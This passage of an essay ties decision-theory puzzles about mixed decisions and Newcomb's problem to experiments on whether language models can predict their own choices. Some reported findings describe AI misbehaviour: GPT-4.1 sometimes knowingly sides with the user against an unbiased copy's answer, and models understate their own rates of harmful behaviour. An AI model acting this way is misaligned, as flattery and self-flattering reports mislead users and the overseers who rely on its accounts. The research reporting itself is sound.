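At the balance point, as in matching pennies, equal payoffs permit the man to randomize but give him no reason to use particular odds. Allan Gibbard raised this objection in 1992 and called strategies like the man's spinner "weakly self-ratifying". If the man always breaks ties by staying, his credence of 45% was wrong, and a good predictor would have sent Death to Damascus.

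A second difficulty is that an agent can settle on a credence about what he will do without having chosen what to do. A man who is 45% confident that he will ride still has to get on the camel or stay off it.

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, accepts this consequence. He starts from a maxim he names after Edith Piaf, the singer of "Non, je ne regrette rien", which says that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decision. Anyone who decides firmly on Aleppo or on Damascus violates it. Arntzenius tentatively suggests that making a mixed decision just is having certain credences about one's acts at the end of rational deliberation. Decision theory would then be used to evaluate those credences rather than to classify acts as rational or irrational. He admits that this is an odd view. It explains what is special about 45%, since no other credence survives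 deliberation, but it doesn't help the man choose a city. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects on different grounds that in many such cases the proposal relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities, and he tentatively defends an alternative by James Joyce.

Joyce keeps the view that decision theory evaluates acts. He uses a version of an example by Egan in which a brain lesion takes the place of the predictor. An assassin is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a lesion that gives them more nerve but makes their hands shake. Of those with the lesion, 80% can bring themselves to shoot, and they always miss. Of the others, 10% shoot, and they always hit.

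At first the assassin thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and looks like the better option. But leaning towards shooting is evidence of the lesion. Joyce compares an assassin who ignores this evidence to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she has face down. She should keep recalculating until her leanings give her no new evidence. She reaches that point when she puts the chance of a lesion at 25%, which makes shooting worth 0. With the conditional probabilities held fixed, her credence that she will shoot is then about 32%.

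In practice, the rule she follows affects whether she gets there. Sona Ghosh ran the example on a computer for Harper's chapter, adding 30 to every payoff because one of the rules doesn't work with negative numbers. That rule, borrowed from evolutionary theory, reached 32% after 164 steps. Another, by the game theorist John Nash, ended up alternating between about 7% and 86%, and converged only after Ghosh made the steps smaller, as Skyrms suggested.

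Joyce holds that at the equilibrium the assassin may shoot, hold her fire or toss a coin, since she has used all her evidence and the options come out equal. He calls this *picking*. If she picks shooting, she will conclude that she probably has the lesion and will regret her choice. Joyce replies that her decision can't give her a lesion, and that she doesn't at present fully trust the later belief that would make her regret it. Permission to pick any option doesn't make her credence of 32% true, because she could still shoot every time.

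Harper thinks that Joyce's own conditions may nevertheless favor the mixture. Joyce holds that the present value of each option should be an average of the values it would have after each possible decision, weighted by how likely the assassin is to make that decision. Ghosh wrote this as three equations and reports a single solution, in which the assassin is certain to decide on the mixture, but adds that the solution changes when a coefficient is altered in its thirteenth decimal place. This happens because one equation is an exact weighted average of the other two. The equations therefore allow any probability of deciding on the mixture, from 0 to 1, so the argument does not support the mixture over picking.

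### Paying for a coin

Arif Ahmed uses a coin to challenge the causal theorist. Suppose that Aleppo is now as easy to reach as Damascus, that Death predicts people perfectly but can't foresee a coin toss, and that a man can buy the use of a fair coin for 1. If he chooses a city without the coin, he is certain to die, which is a loss of 10. If he uses the coin, he has an even chance of surviving, so his expected loss is 5 + 1 = 6. But at his deliberational equilibrium he is 50% confident that Death is in each city, so he calculates an expected loss of only 5 for going to either one without the coin, and a causal theorist therefore declines it.

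Joyce defends the man's refusal to pay for the coin. The man will die in whichever city he picks and would have survived in the other, but he can't know which is which until he has picked. On his evidence beforehand, either city gives him an even chance of surviving, so he would be paying for odds he already has. Joyce does think the man should pay if someone offers him the coin before he faces the choice of a city, because he is then comparing the coin with a choice that will be predicted.

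Harper finds the argument strong enough to make him reconsider his long-held view that rational choices must be ratifiable, but he would still be unwilling to pick a city against a perfect predictor. He has good reason to be reluctant, because the man's credence about his own choice doesn't protect him, even if it is perfectly calibrated. If half of the people like him go to each city, the predictor still knows which half each person belongs to, and none of them survives.

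### Newcomb's problem with a coin

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and otherwise left that box empty. Evidential theorists usually take one box, since people who do so tend to find the million. Causal theorists take both, because the contents are fixed and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way.

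Now let the agent toss a biased coin that makes it one-box with probability q. The value of the coin depends on what the predictor can foresee and on what it does with that knowledge:

- *It foresees the result of the toss.* The box is full exactly when the coin tells the agent to one-box, so the agent gets $1,000,000 with probability q and $1,000 otherwise.
- *It knows only the bias, and fills the box with probability q.* The average is the same, but the agent may now also get nothing, or $1,001,000.
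- *It knows only the bias, and fills the box if one-boxing is more likely than not.* A coin that barely favors one-boxing is then enough to secure the million.
- *It punishes randomizing.* Robert Nozick, who introduced the problem to philosophers in 1969, had the predictor leave the box empty if it expects the agent to choose by a random event.

| What the predictor does | Always one-box | One-box with probability 51% | Always two-box |
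|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees the toss | $1,000,000 | $510,490 | $1,000 |
| Fills the box with probability q | $1,000,000 | $510,490 | $1,000 |
| Fills the box if q is above 50% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,490 | $1,000 |
| Punishes randomizing | $1,000,000 | $490 | $1,000 |

Only the third predictor makes the coin worthwhile. At 51% the box is certain to be full, and 49% of the time the agent also takes the extra $1,000, so the average is 1,000,000 + 0.49 × 1,000 = $1,000,490. At 50.1% the average is $1,000,499. There is no best bias, because the average keeps rising towards $1,000,500 as q falls towards 50%, but at exactly 50% the box is empty and the agent averages $500. A one-in-2,000 chance that the predictor misjudges the coin and leaves the box empty would more than cancel the advantage at 51%, since the expected loss of $500 exceeds the gain of $490.

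The 51% plan isn't ratifiable, because an agent that has settled on it believes the box is full and so expects to get $1,001,000 by skipping the coin toss and taking both boxes. A predictor who expected this would have left the box empty, so the agent can profit from the coin only if it is disposed to go through with the toss.

An agent that always follows its coin can accurately predict its choice probabilities whatever the coin's bias, so accuracy doesn't help it choose a bias, even though the payoffs from different biases differ by almost a million dollars. *FixDT* proposes choosing the consistent prediction with the best consequences, but this rule doesn't determine a bias under the third predictor, because no consistent prediction is best.

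### Leap

The philosopher Hilary Greaves described a similar problem for belief in 2013. In her example "Leap", Bob stands at the edge of a chasm and wonders whether he can jump across. Confidence helps him, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. If he is 30% confident, for example, his chance is 30%. The problem is how confident he should be.

Like the agent that acts exactly as it predicts, Bob will be right whatever credence he adopts, because his chance of landing safely follows his confidence. Evidence about the width of the chasm or the strength of his legs can't favor one credence over another, since that relationship already takes it into account. The quadratic score would favor certainty, but it would score certainty of falling and certainty of landing safely equally. Bob prefers the second because he wants to live, but many philosophers doubt that this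 desire is a reason to believe anything.

Letting accuracy decide can also go badly wrong, as another of Greaves's examples shows. Emily sees a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If she is certain that the first child is there, each of the ten comes out with a probability of 50%. If she is certain that the first child isn't there, all ten come out. If she believes what she sees, she scores 1 for the first child and 0.5 for each of the others, or 6 in total. If she denies it, she scores −1 for the first child but 1 for each of the others, or 9 in total. Most people think she would be irrational to accept this trade. A consistency requirement rules it out, since the first child is there whatever she believes, but the same requirement rules out nothing in Bob's case.

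### Deliberation and the two decision theories

Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, argues that causal decision theorists should take one box in Newcomb's problem. He points out that the decision and the act are different events. If an agent is committed to one-boxing early enough, the commitment may cause both the act and the prediction. One-boxing is then rational on ordinary causal grounds, without backward causation. The same would hold for a commitment to toss a 51% coin. Spohn concedes that people usually hear of the boxes only when they are standing in front of them, so he has to suppose that they were committed all along, simply by being rational, and discover this when they deliberate.

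Ellery Eells and Jeffrey argued that even evidential theorists should take both boxes. In their view, whatever lets the predictor foresee a choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires, so an agent who knows these already has the evidence that her act would give her. Philosophers call such self-knowledge a *metatickle*. Given the metatickle, one-boxing no longer makes the million more likely.

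Skyrms showed that deliberation may not get that far. For an evidential theorist, one box is better as long as one-boxing raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point, since 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000. Skyrms assumed that this difference in probability is large while the agent is undecided and shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice. Suppose, for illustration, that the difference is 3.2 × t × (1 − t), where t is her credence that she will take both boxes. At t = 50%, it is 80 percentage points, so one box looks much better. As a result, t falls, and the difference shrinks. At t = 0.03% the two options are equally good, and she stops there, almost certain that she will one-box. She ends up taking both boxes only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure that she will.

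Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks she stops too early. When the options come out equal, her act still carries some evidence about the box, so she can learn more by examining her own inclinations. In his model, the gap is a separate variable that keeps shrinking as she deliberates, whatever her current credence in each act. If it starts at 80 points and halves with each round of reflection, the evidence from one-boxing is still worth $1,562 after nine rounds but only $781 after ten, which is less than the $1,000 in the second box. If she had been moving toward one-boxing, she now reverses and ends up certain that she will take both. Huttegger shows that this holds for a wide class of models, provided that only expected value and the shrinking gap drive deliberation.

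David Lewis had objected that the metatickle defense covers only agents with full self-knowledge, although people without it need advice too. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of the two theories. He accepts that the gap between them may remain if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she can find out by reflection. He says that such an agent doesn't regard herself as acting with *integrity*, by which he means acting purely on her credences, her desires and the decision rule she accepts. He doesn't consider her belief irrational, but it means that she expects hidden factors to influence her choice.

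Whether this limit applies to an agent who tosses a biased coin depends on what the predictor knows. If the predictor knows only the bias, and the agent knows it too, the result of the toss gives her no further evidence about the box. Once the coin has landed, evidential decision theory also favors taking both boxes, and it disagrees with causal decision theory only about which bias to choose beforehand. But if the predictor foresees the toss, the result is still evidence about the box, however well the agent knows herself. She may know all her own beliefs and desires and correctly state her odds as 51%, but the predictor also knows how the coin will land.

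## What experiments with language models show

Most experiments on self-prediction ask language models hypothetical questions and test the prediction and the behavior in separate runs. The results show how well a model predicts the odds of its choices when it doesn't announce those odds before choosing. There is little evidence, most of it indirect, on whether a model can find odds that stay correct after it announces them.

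### Training a model to predict its own replies

The models that Binder and colleagues tested were poor at predicting themselves at first. They did about as well as always guessing the most common answer, and they refused about half of the questions. The researchers then *finetuned* each model, which means they trained it further on a smaller set of examples, about 30,000 in this case. Each example paired a question about the model's reply to some prompt, such as what the reply's second character would be, with the correct answer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompts that were not in the finetuning examples.

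A model could improve like this by learning patterns that any observer could learn. To check, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behavior. Llama 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o scored 49.4% on its own replies, and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o stopped getting better at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

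The suggested explanation is *self-simulation*. While computing a single token, the model may work out how it would reply to the prompt and then identify the feature in question. This would explain why the models failed to predict features of their longer replies, such as the main character's name in a story or whether a film review would be positive. They also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

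This kind of self-simulation suits the hypothetical query, because the model only has to simulate its response to the prompt it was given. For a self-including query, it would have to simulate its choice after an answer it hasn't written yet, then adjust that answer until it matched the simulated choice. The models Binder and colleagues tested struggled with much simpler tasks.

### Predicting a distribution

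Binder and colleagues found that the finetuned models had learned something about their less likely replies, although the training examples recorded only each model's most likely reply. Suppose a model asked to name an animal writes "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second character is then "a" in 70% of its replies, so a well-calibrated model should predict "a" 70% of the time. The researchers sampled 20 replies and 20 predictions for each of 1,000 prompts and compared the frequencies. For Llama's second characters, the average gap fell from 23.0 percentage points before training to 8.7 after it. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, had a gap of 21.3 points.

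In each run of this test, the model answers "a" or "e" rather than stating a number, so the 70% shows up only when the answers are counted across runs. A model that simulates one random reply each time would pass even if it had no estimate of its odds to report.

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) does collect numerical probabilities from models. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, includes 196 ethical dilemmas with two possible actions, chosen because three other models disagreed about them. A model first reasons at length and states its probability of taking each action, and the researchers average these probabilities over ten runs. In separate runs, without reasoning, they ask the model to predict what it would state after reasoning. They also ask it for an immediate judgment on the dilemma. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned probabilities than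 its immediate judgments were, so it could partly predict how reasoning would change its answer.

That ability is useful for a model whose choice probabilities average over many possible lines of reasoning. But the benchmark compares one stated probability with another. A model that outputs "70%" after reasoning might still take the same action every time, as GPT-4o did when Jang and colleagues gave it a 70/30 target.

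Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether a model can describe its whole range of answers in words. An ideal reply to "What is the main city of France?" might be that the model is 75% sure it is Paris, but that it could be Toulouse or Marseille. To score such a summary, they had a second model fill in missing words in new answers, once given the summary and once given 50 sampled answers. A summary scored better when the second model's guesses were more alike in the two cases.

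Asking the model directly for a summary was not reliably better than taking its most likely answer. For Qwen2.5 72B, an open model from Alibaba, the most likely answer scored 91, a requested summary 94 and a summary written after reasoning 96, where lower is better. In 36% of the questions, the summaries written after reasoning listed several answers although the model always gave the same one. Models trained for reasoning did no better.

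Showing the model 20 of its own sampled answers and asking it to summarize them did work, lowering the score to 84. The model then estimated its odds from a sample, as an outside observer would. An agent with access to copies of itself could do the same before announcing its odds, though the sample would come from a context without the announcement.

### Self-knowledge or knowledge of language models

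If a model predicts itself better than another model predicts it, the reason may be general differences between the two. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore compared nearly identical models. They used 21 open models without finetuning them, including some that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

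In the experiment closest to self-prediction, researchers gave a model the beginning of a text and two candidate next words. They read its probabilities for the two words directly from the network. Separately, they asked it questions such as which word was the better continuation, and measured how strongly it preferred each answer. If models had special access to their own probabilities, a model's answers should have matched its own probabilities better than those of a nearly identical model, but they didn't. The more similar two models were, the better one's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from this trend.

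This weakens Binder and colleagues' argument, because GPT-4o and Llama are very different models. It doesn't refute the argument, because Song and colleagues tested only models that hadn't been trained to predict themselves. Asking which word is "better" is also different from asking which word the model would write. A model could judge the words well and still produce them with probabilities that don't match its judgments.

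In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a much larger test, with nine behavioral evaluations and twelve model configurations from six companies. In one evaluation, a model answers an exam question correctly and a user then disagrees. The researchers measure how often the model gives in for each exam subject and ask it to predict these rates. They score the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

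| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given a description of the situations | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| The model, shown the exact questions | 0.24 |
| The same, but asked about capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior, averaged | 0.53 |

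More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself didn't. A different model that saw the same record predicted the model's behavior better than the model itself did. When models saw the exact questions, their predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models were describing AI assistants in general.

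The one clear effect of asking about "you" was that, on evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for a generic agent. The larger models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) were not detectably better than the smaller ones at predicting themselves, although the margin of error does not rule out a small advantage.

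A poor result on a test of self-knowledge means little if all models behave alike, because there is then nothing distinctive for a model to know about itself. This was nearly the case for plain exam accuracy, where only about 4% of the reliably measured variation was specific to a model. On tasks where models use tools and must follow a policy, the figure was as high as 97%, so self-knowledge could have helped a great deal.

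These results don't necessarily contradict those of Binder and colleagues, because the two groups asked about different things. Blandfort and Pawar asked how often a model gives in over hundreds of exam questions, which is an average over many contexts, while Binder and colleagues asked about features such as the second character of a single reply. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated the earlier training with about 30,000 examples, Llama's accuracy on single prompts rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its descriptions of its general behavior only rose from 0.18 to 0.19.

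They hypothesize that this happens because, when a model is about to reply, its internal state already contains information about the reply, and finetuning only has to connect that information to the question. No single computation contains a rate over many situations, so finetuning can only teach the model to memorize it. If this is right, an agent can predict its odds more easily for its next one-word choice than for a choice it makes after reasoning at length. The odds for the one-word choice are present in the computation that is about to produce the word, while the odds for the later choice are an average over many texts the agent hasn't written.

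### Training changes the behavior it describes

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach models their own rates, using a collection of yes-or-no questions from Anthropic covering 151 kinds of behavior. Each training example contained several questions of one kind, followed by "Out of 100 questions like these, in how many would you answer Yes?" The correct answer was the model's own measured rate, such as 83. Finetuning on these examples made the models better at describing themselves but also changed how they answered the questions, which Blandfort and Pawar call a fixed-point problem.

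The researchers describe a round of training as a map from one model to another:

G(M) = finetune(M₀, behavior(M))

Let G(M) be the model produced by finetuning a fresh copy of the original model, M₀, on a record of model M's behavior. The first round records M₀ and produces M₁ = G(M₀). M₁ has learned to describe M₀, so its description of itself is right only to the extent that it still behaves as M₀ did. If it doesn't, one can record M₁'s behavior, finetune a fresh copy of M₀ on the new record, and repeat. A fixed point is a model with G(M) = M, whose training record is still true of it. The same retraining loop arises with predictive models, except that here the prediction acts through the model's parameters instead of its context.

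If M₁ behaves exactly like M₀, the second round uses the same training data as the first. Repeating the training procedure exactly then produces the same model, so G(M₁) = M₁ and one round is enough to reach a fixed point. The *drift*, which is how much behavior changes in the first round, measures how far a model is from this ideal case.

Blandfort and Pawar measured drift using each model's bias towards saying yes. The answer that displays the behavior is "yes" in some questions and "no" in others. If a model displays a behavior in 80% of the first kind and 55% of the second, for example, its *acquiescence gap* is 25 percentage points. These gaps vary between models much more than the plain rates do, so general knowledge of AI helps little in predicting them. The table gives correlations for 40 kinds of behavior that the researchers left out of the training data.

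| Model | Drift | Before training, with its own gaps | After training, with its old gaps | After training, with its new gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 points | −0.17 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5 points | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 points | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27 points | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.93 |

Gemma, an open model from Google, is the clearest success. Training moved its gaps by only about 5 percentage points, so the record it learned from was still nearly accurate, and its descriptions fit its old and new behavior almost equally well. Llama's gaps moved by about 27 points, and Blandfort and Pawar write that the finetuned Llama partly describes its behavior before finetuning.

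The figures support that reading only in part. Llama's descriptions fit its new behavior better than its old behavior, at 0.93 against 0.74, and the first figure is probably too low because it comes from a smaller sample. Qwen best fits the idea of an outdated self-description, since its descriptions match its old behavior better than its new behavior. DeepSeek drifted least but describes itself worst, so its low score can't be due to drift. Its low drift kept the training record accurate, but it probably learned less from the training.

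A correlation can also be high when every description is off by the same amount. A model that understated every gap by 20 points could still have a correlation of 1, but a consistent self-prediction must also get the size of the gaps right.

Blandfort and Pawar report only one round, so it is unknown whether further rounds would converge. Gemma's small drift suggests that it started near a fixed point, but that point could be repelling. Llama could still converge if each later change were smaller than the one before. A second round would give a first indication by showing whether Llama's gaps move by much less than 27 points.

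Finetuning can also make self-predictions look better by making a model behave more like other models. On an evaluation of how demographic details affect decisions, the correlation between Gemma's self-descriptions and its behavior rose by 0.408. But the correlation for predictions based on other models' average behavior also rose, by 0.119, which leaves 0.289 that might reflect self-knowledge. For Llama the remainder was 0.092, and it disappeared when the researchers trained Llama on single prompts, as Binder and colleagues had done.

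Binder and colleagues knew about both problems. They scored each finetuned model against its new behavior and trained the rival model on that behavior too. To check whether training had only made replies more predictable, they reselected the test prompts so that replies were equally varied before and after training, and GPT-4o's results still held.

To change the model's behavior, they also took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and finetuned it on 1,000 replies written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about its own behavior. On prompts where its replies had changed, it predicted its new reply 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7% of the time. Self-simulation would produce this result, because a model that works out its reply afresh doesn't rely on a stored record of its old behavior.

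### Consulting a copy

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, studied a practical use of hypothetical queries. They asked GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model to make decisions, such as whether to approve someone's loan, and gave the applicant's race and gender. In some runs, they told the model to answer as it would if it didn't know these details. They could check exactly whether it had done so by removing the details and asking again.

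The models did badly. When GPT-4.1 simply answered, its log odds of saying yes differed from those of its blinded version by 3.85 on average, a factor of about 47 in the odds. When it tried to answer as if it didn't know, the average difference grew to 9.24. Qwen's average difference grew from 1.34 to 5.46.

The researchers then gave each model a tool for sending a question to a fresh copy of itself. GPT-4.1 used the tool in 35% of the cases in which it had to estimate its blinded decision. To test how the copy's answer affects the model's final decision, the researchers inserted a "yes" or a "no" from the copy into the conversation. This comes close to measuring the reaction function, because the context now contains a report of what the model would choose.

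In a second set of scenarios, the user described a dispute with another person and asked who was right. The copy saw the same two accounts without learning which was the user's. GPT-4.1 agreed with the copy in 83% of cases when the copy had sided with the user and in 76% when it had sided with the other person. Because GPT-4.1 had seen the copy's unbiased answer, Christian and Mazor infer that it was sometimes knowingly favoring the user.

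If one treats the two reports as announcements of 100% and 0%, a straight line between the results has a slope of 0.59 and a fixed point at about 59%. The analogy is rough because the percentages are shares of many disputes, not the odds in any single one. A model might follow the copy every time in some disputes and never in others. The copy also had a different context, and it named a choice instead of stating a probability. The models had also been told to avoid bias, which gave them a reason to defer to the copy's report.

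### How to measure the reaction function

None of these experiments measures how a model's choices change when different self-predictions are written into its context. This would be straightforward to do, and Xiao and colleagues have already used most of the procedure for another purpose. They told models to produce a 1 with a stated probability, tried every whole percentage from 0 to 100, collected 100 replies for each and plotted the results against the stated values. To measure f, an experimenter would replace that instruction with a question about the model's odds and an answer in the model's own turn, such as "I will choose heads with a probability of 70%", and then ask for the choice. The fixed points are where the resulting curve crosses the diagonal.

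With 100 replies, each point on the curve has a margin of error of about ten percentage points near even odds. But if the curve is close to a straight line, all 10,100 replies together determine its slope to within about 0.03. The experimenter could then collect more replies near the crossing. With an open model that answers in one word, the experimenter can read the network's probabilities for "heads" and "tails" directly instead of sampling.

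How closely a model follows a stated probability can depend on the wording of the prompt. When Xiao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 only the probability of a 1, the frequency of 1s was off by 25 percentage points on average. When the prompt gave the probabilities of both outcomes, the average error was 12 points. An experimenter would therefore have to measure f separately for each phrasing of the announcement.

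A change in the model's choices also wouldn't show that it had responded to a prediction about itself. It might respond the same way to any mention of 70%, or treat the figure as an order. Repeating the test with a sentence about another model's odds, and again with an instruction, would help to tell these explanations apart. The fixed points of the first curve would be the same under any of them, but how far the result carries over to other contexts would depend on which is right.

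Models may also treat some of the inserted predictions as mistakes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025), the experimenter inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When the experimenter also added a pattern representing "bread" to the network's internal activity before the reply, the model accepted the word as intended. Apparently it checked the reply against what it had been about to write.

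Inserted predictions are still valid, because a language model computes the same probabilities from the same text whether it sampled "70%" itself or an experimenter typed it. But a model that would almost never announce 5% might disregard that figure, so its choice probabilities could respond differently there than they do near its usual answers. Experimenters should therefore record how likely the model was to write each number, and rely most on results for the predictions it would make by itself.

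The last step is to let the model choose which prediction to announce, and see whether its predictions fall near a fixed point of the curve or near its odds without an announcement. If the fixed point and those odds differ, a model that regularly announced the fixed point without having seen any of the measurements would be taking its own announcement into account.

The choice of task also matters, because an experiment reveals little if the model always picks heads. If an instruction-trained model treats its own forecast as an instruction, its probability of choosing heads may jump from 0% to 100% as the announced probability passes 50%. If it evens out its choices instead, as Foster's models did, the probability may drop from 100% to 0%, leaving no correct prediction. Testing only 40% and 60% would show the direction of the change but not whether it was a jump or a steep slope, so the announced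 values should be closest together around 50%.
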